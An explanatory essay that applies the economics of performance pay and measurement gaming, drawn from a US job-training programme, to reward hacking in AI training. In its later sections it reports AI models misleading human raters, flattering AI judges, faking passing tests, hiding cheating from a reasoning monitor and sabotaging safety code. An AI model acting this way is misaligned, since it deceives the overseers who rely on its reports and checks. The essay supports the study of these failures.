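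The centres could influence which day that was. Under an earlier programme, some had kept unemployed people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them. The department now told centres to discharge anyone who had received no training for 90 days. Courty and Marschke (2003) report in *Making Government Accountable* that, on average, centres discharged trainees on the last day of training if they already had jobs. They discharged the others as soon as they found work, or on the 90th day if they found none. The centres' employment rates would have been 20% lower if they had reported every trainee's status as of the end of training.

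This could give people time to find a job, but targets also affected when centres discharged trainees. Many centres still had unemployed trainees on their books at the end of the financial year. Centres that were comfortably above their target, or hopelessly below it, tended to discharge them at once, while those only just above it had reason to hold them over until the next year. The centres that timed discharges this way the most also produced the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. Courty and Marschke suspect that managing the timing took staff away from training.

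In 1990 the department began to measure employment over the three months after discharge instead. Courty and Marschke surveyed administrators, and nine of the eleven who answered this part said staff then began tracking people for those three months. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees until the third month. All the administrators said contact stopped after the third month. Some of this help may have been useful, but the new measure may only have shifted the centres' attention to a date three months later.

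*The Performance of Performance Standards*, which studied the same programme, confirmed that the short-run measures were weakly related to long-run benefits, and sometimes in the wrong direction. But it found that cream-skimming, a feared distortion in which centres admit the applicants who will look best in the figures, made little difference to the programme's efficiency.

### Why a strong bonus can do harm

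Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why paying for countable results is risky when a job has several parts. For example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores will spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A bonus affects how people divide their time as well as how hard they work. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the bonus should be for the other parts that compete with it for time. A fixed wage may even be the best contract if people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

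A small example shows how much a bad measure can cost. Suppose a call-centre employee can put effort into speed and into thoroughness, and the employer values both equally:

value = speed + thoroughness

cost of effort = (speed² + thoroughness²) / 2

The best plan is one unit of speed and one of thoroughness, which together are worth 2 and cost 1, leaving a surplus of 1. The employer can't observe either kind of effort, so it pays a bonus for each call closed. Each unit of speed raises the number of calls closed by 1, and each unit of thoroughness lowers it by 0.5.

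With a bonus of s per call, the employee does best by choosing s units of speed and −0.5s units of thoroughness. Negative thoroughness means working to get rid of customers, for instance by sending them to another department. The surplus is then 0.5s − 0.625s². The table compares this with a measure that depends only on speed.

| Bonus | Surplus if the measure punishes thoroughness | Surplus if the measure ignores thoroughness |
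|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | −0.125 | 0.50 |

The first measure can produce at most 10% of the possible surplus, and a bonus above 0.8 is worse than no bonus. The second measure can produce half.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, gives a formula for these limits. It assumes that effort has the simple cost above and that the employee doesn't mind risk. Write what the employer values as f = (1, 1) and what the measure rewards as g = (1, −0.5). Then:

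share of the possible surplus = (f · g)² / ((f · f) × (g · g))

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so f · g is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The share is 0.5² / (2 × 1.25), or 10%. For g = (1, 0), the share is 1² / (2 × 1), or 50%. Doubling every number in g leaves the share unchanged, because the employer can halve the bonus to compensate. The share depends on whether the measure rewards the right things in the right proportions.

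The loss is smaller if the activities help each other. In one of Budde's examples, the simple formula gives a share of one half, but the true share is three quarters because doing more of one activity makes the other easier. A writer who has to explain an argument clearly may notice that it is wrong, so rewarding clarity alone could still improve accuracy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other ways to protect work that nobody can measure. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. It can also forbid distractions instead of rewarding the work, for example by barring a salaried employee from doing private business during office hours. These ideas would explain why a newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed salary.

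### Mixing judgement with counts

Many employers use both kinds of measure. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, is famous for paying its workers for each piece they produce. But according to Baker and colleagues, half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on managers' judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Investment banks can count the fees a banker brings in, but most also put considerable effort into judging the quality of the deals and the training of younger colleagues.

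Baker and colleagues work out when such mixtures succeed. In their model, only the employee knows how strongly effort will affect the count on a given day. Suppose effort is equally valuable every day, but it raises the count twice as much as it should on half the days and not at all on the other half. A bonus at the full rate would make the employee work twice as hard as is sensible on the first kind of day and do nothing on the second. The best bonus is the full rate divided by (1 + the variance of this effect). The variance here is 1, so the employer should pay half the full rate.

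A supervisor who can tell the two kinds of day apart could do better by deciding afterwards how much the count should matter. This differs from adding a separate score for teamwork. The supervisor accepts the count but asks whether it was easy to reach, or whether the employee neglected something else to reach it.

A bonus based on judgement depends on trust, because a court can enforce a bonus for a count but not one that depends on the employer's opinion. The employer may be tempted to say that the work was poor and keep the money, and only its reputation and the value of keeping good workers prevent this. Better counts can weaken employees' trust in the judged bonus, because an employer that could manage well enough with counts alone has less to lose from breaking its word. In other cases, better counts make the working relationship more valuable and so make the promise more believable.

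Unlike an employer, an AI developer can combine human judgements with countable results without having to make any promises, because training changes a model whether or not the model trusts the developer.

### How models exploit ratings, rubrics and checks

In training, the reward acts as the bonus, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model works somewhat like a worker's dislike of effort. A weak penalty (a small β) therefore acts like a large bonus. The parallel isn't exact, because drifting doesn't in itself harm the developer. But if the reward measures the wrong thing, pushing harder for high rewards can make the model worse in the same way.

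In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave human raters 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers a model gave before and after RLHF were correct. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming tasks. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It learned to present invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that were hard to check, because such answers earned higher rewards.

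Newer models have exploited preferences too. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025. That year, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had avoided reward models when training its model to reason, because the model being trained tends to exploit them in long runs. DeepSeek used preferences in a later stage to make the model more helpful, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

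Rubrics can fail in a similar way when an AI judge applies them. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that a model in training began to open its answers with compliments to the user and to add remarks about how good the answers were. Both habits raised the AI judge's scores without improving the answers. The researchers wrote an extra rubric to penalise them, much as the Department of Labor wrote its 90-day rule.

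Flattery doesn't affect automatic checks, but a model can look for gaps in them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that was learning to program and discovered it could make a program stop early and report success before all the tests had run. The model often stated this plan in its written reasoning, so a second model could detect the cheating by reading it. The researchers then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed such a plan. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Like Bartlett's appraisal scores, the reasoning became less useful as evidence once a reward depended on it.

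Models may also learn a general tendency to do what the grader wants, beyond individual tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. This is stronger evidence of a general tendency than a single trick would be, because the researchers chose what the grader supposedly wanted. A model that had learned only particular habits, such as writing long answers, would have no reason to follow a newly described grader. But the experiment covers one run of one model, and most released models do receive safety training.

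### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Training a model tests many more ways to raise a score than an employee would try. The model may produce many answers to each of thousands of prompts, and any trick that earns a high reward becomes more common. The call centre formula shows why this matters. Suppose a measure rewards two useful qualities in the right proportions, so that it can produce the whole possible surplus. If a worthless trick also raises the score four times as fast as either quality, the lists become f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 1, 4), and the share falls to 2² / (2 × 18), or 11%. The measure would still work perfectly if an employee never discovered the trick, but a developer has to assume that the trick will turn up in training.

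This also limits how much a second measure can help. In the call centre, a good measure of thoroughness would fix the incentive, because the employee can do only two things. An AI answer can vary in thousands of ways, so a handful of measures will always leave some of them unmeasured.

Noise in a performance measure matters less for models than for employees. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Employers worry about risk because employees dislike pay that depends on luck and want higher wages to accept it. Models don't need that compensation, and random errors in their rewards largely average out over a long training run. Developers should therefore usually prefer a noisy measure of the right thing to a precise measure of something slightly wrong, even though many employers would have good reason to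 choose the precise one.

Economists' theories also rely on motives that a model lacks. An employee may behave well to protect a career or reputation, and many people refuse to cheat customers even when cheating would be profitable. A model has no later employer to impress, and although training can give it something that works like a conscience, the developer has to do this with the same imperfect ratings and rubrics.

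Dividing the work is less effective for the same reason. A salaried teacher is unaffected by a colleague's bonus, but when one model does every task, what it learns from one reward can affect how it does the others. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tests and then behaved worse in unrelated situations, sometimes trying to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises largely prevented the spread, which the economics of bonuses would not predict, although the model kept cheating in the exercises themselves.

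Developers are much better off than employers in being able to repeat training with a different measure. The Department of Labor took years to discover how centres were using its rules, and it couldn't go back and test another measure over the same period. A developer can keep a copy of the model from before the problem, correct the reward and train again. It can also train two copies with different rewards and compare them. But retraining only fixes the faults that somebody has noticed. If the developer uses the same detector both to find cheating and to punish it, as in the OpenAI experiment, the model may learn to avoid the detector rather than stop cheating.

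### Current mixtures and the economists' advice

Developers already follow some of the economists' advice, though mostly for their own reasons. They keep incentives weak where they distrust the measure, by penalising drift and by stopping training early, as DeepSeek did with preferences. They tend to use automatic checks for mathematics and programming, and ratings or rubrics where no program can recognise a good answer. Some combine rubrics with checks on the same task, much as Lincoln Electric combined piece rates with managers' judgement.

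*misaligned agents* (2026), an economics paper, points out that even the best contract gives more weight to whatever a company can measure well, so managers focus too much on it. It argues that a company can reduce this distortion through the managers it hires. A developer could similarly choose a starting model with the opposite bias to the raters'. If raters undervalue honest expressions of doubt, for example, the starting model could express slightly too much doubt. Because the final odds of each kind of answer depend on the starting odds, this would partly offset the raters' bias.

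Developers seem to make less use of human judgement to examine the count itself. An expert could read a sample of the programs that passed every test and work out how they passed, as a good supervisor might ask how a salesperson met a target. This is a better use of expensive experts than having them repeat what the tests check. They would need enough time, because the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment had only a few minutes and accepted many wrong answers. If the experts find cheating, the developer should correct the tests and retrain the model. The experts' verdicts should stay out of the reward, because otherwise the model will start learning to satisfy the experts too.

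Courty and Marschke also proposed a way to detect gaming that nobody can see directly. In *A General Test of Gaming*, they compare how closely a measure follows the organisation's true goal before and after rewards depend on it. If the correlation falls, people are probably gaming the measure. Courty and Marschke found evidence of such a fall in a public organisation. A developer could run a similar test by having careful experts score a few hundred answers from before training and a few hundred from after, then checking how well the reward correlates with the experts' scores in each set.

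The correlation in this test can fall even if the model has learned no tricks, because training may make nearly all the AI's answers good and leave little variation to predict. The developer should also check whether the experts' average score rose along with the average reward. If the reward rose while the experts' scores stayed the same or fell, a lack of variation can't be the explanation.
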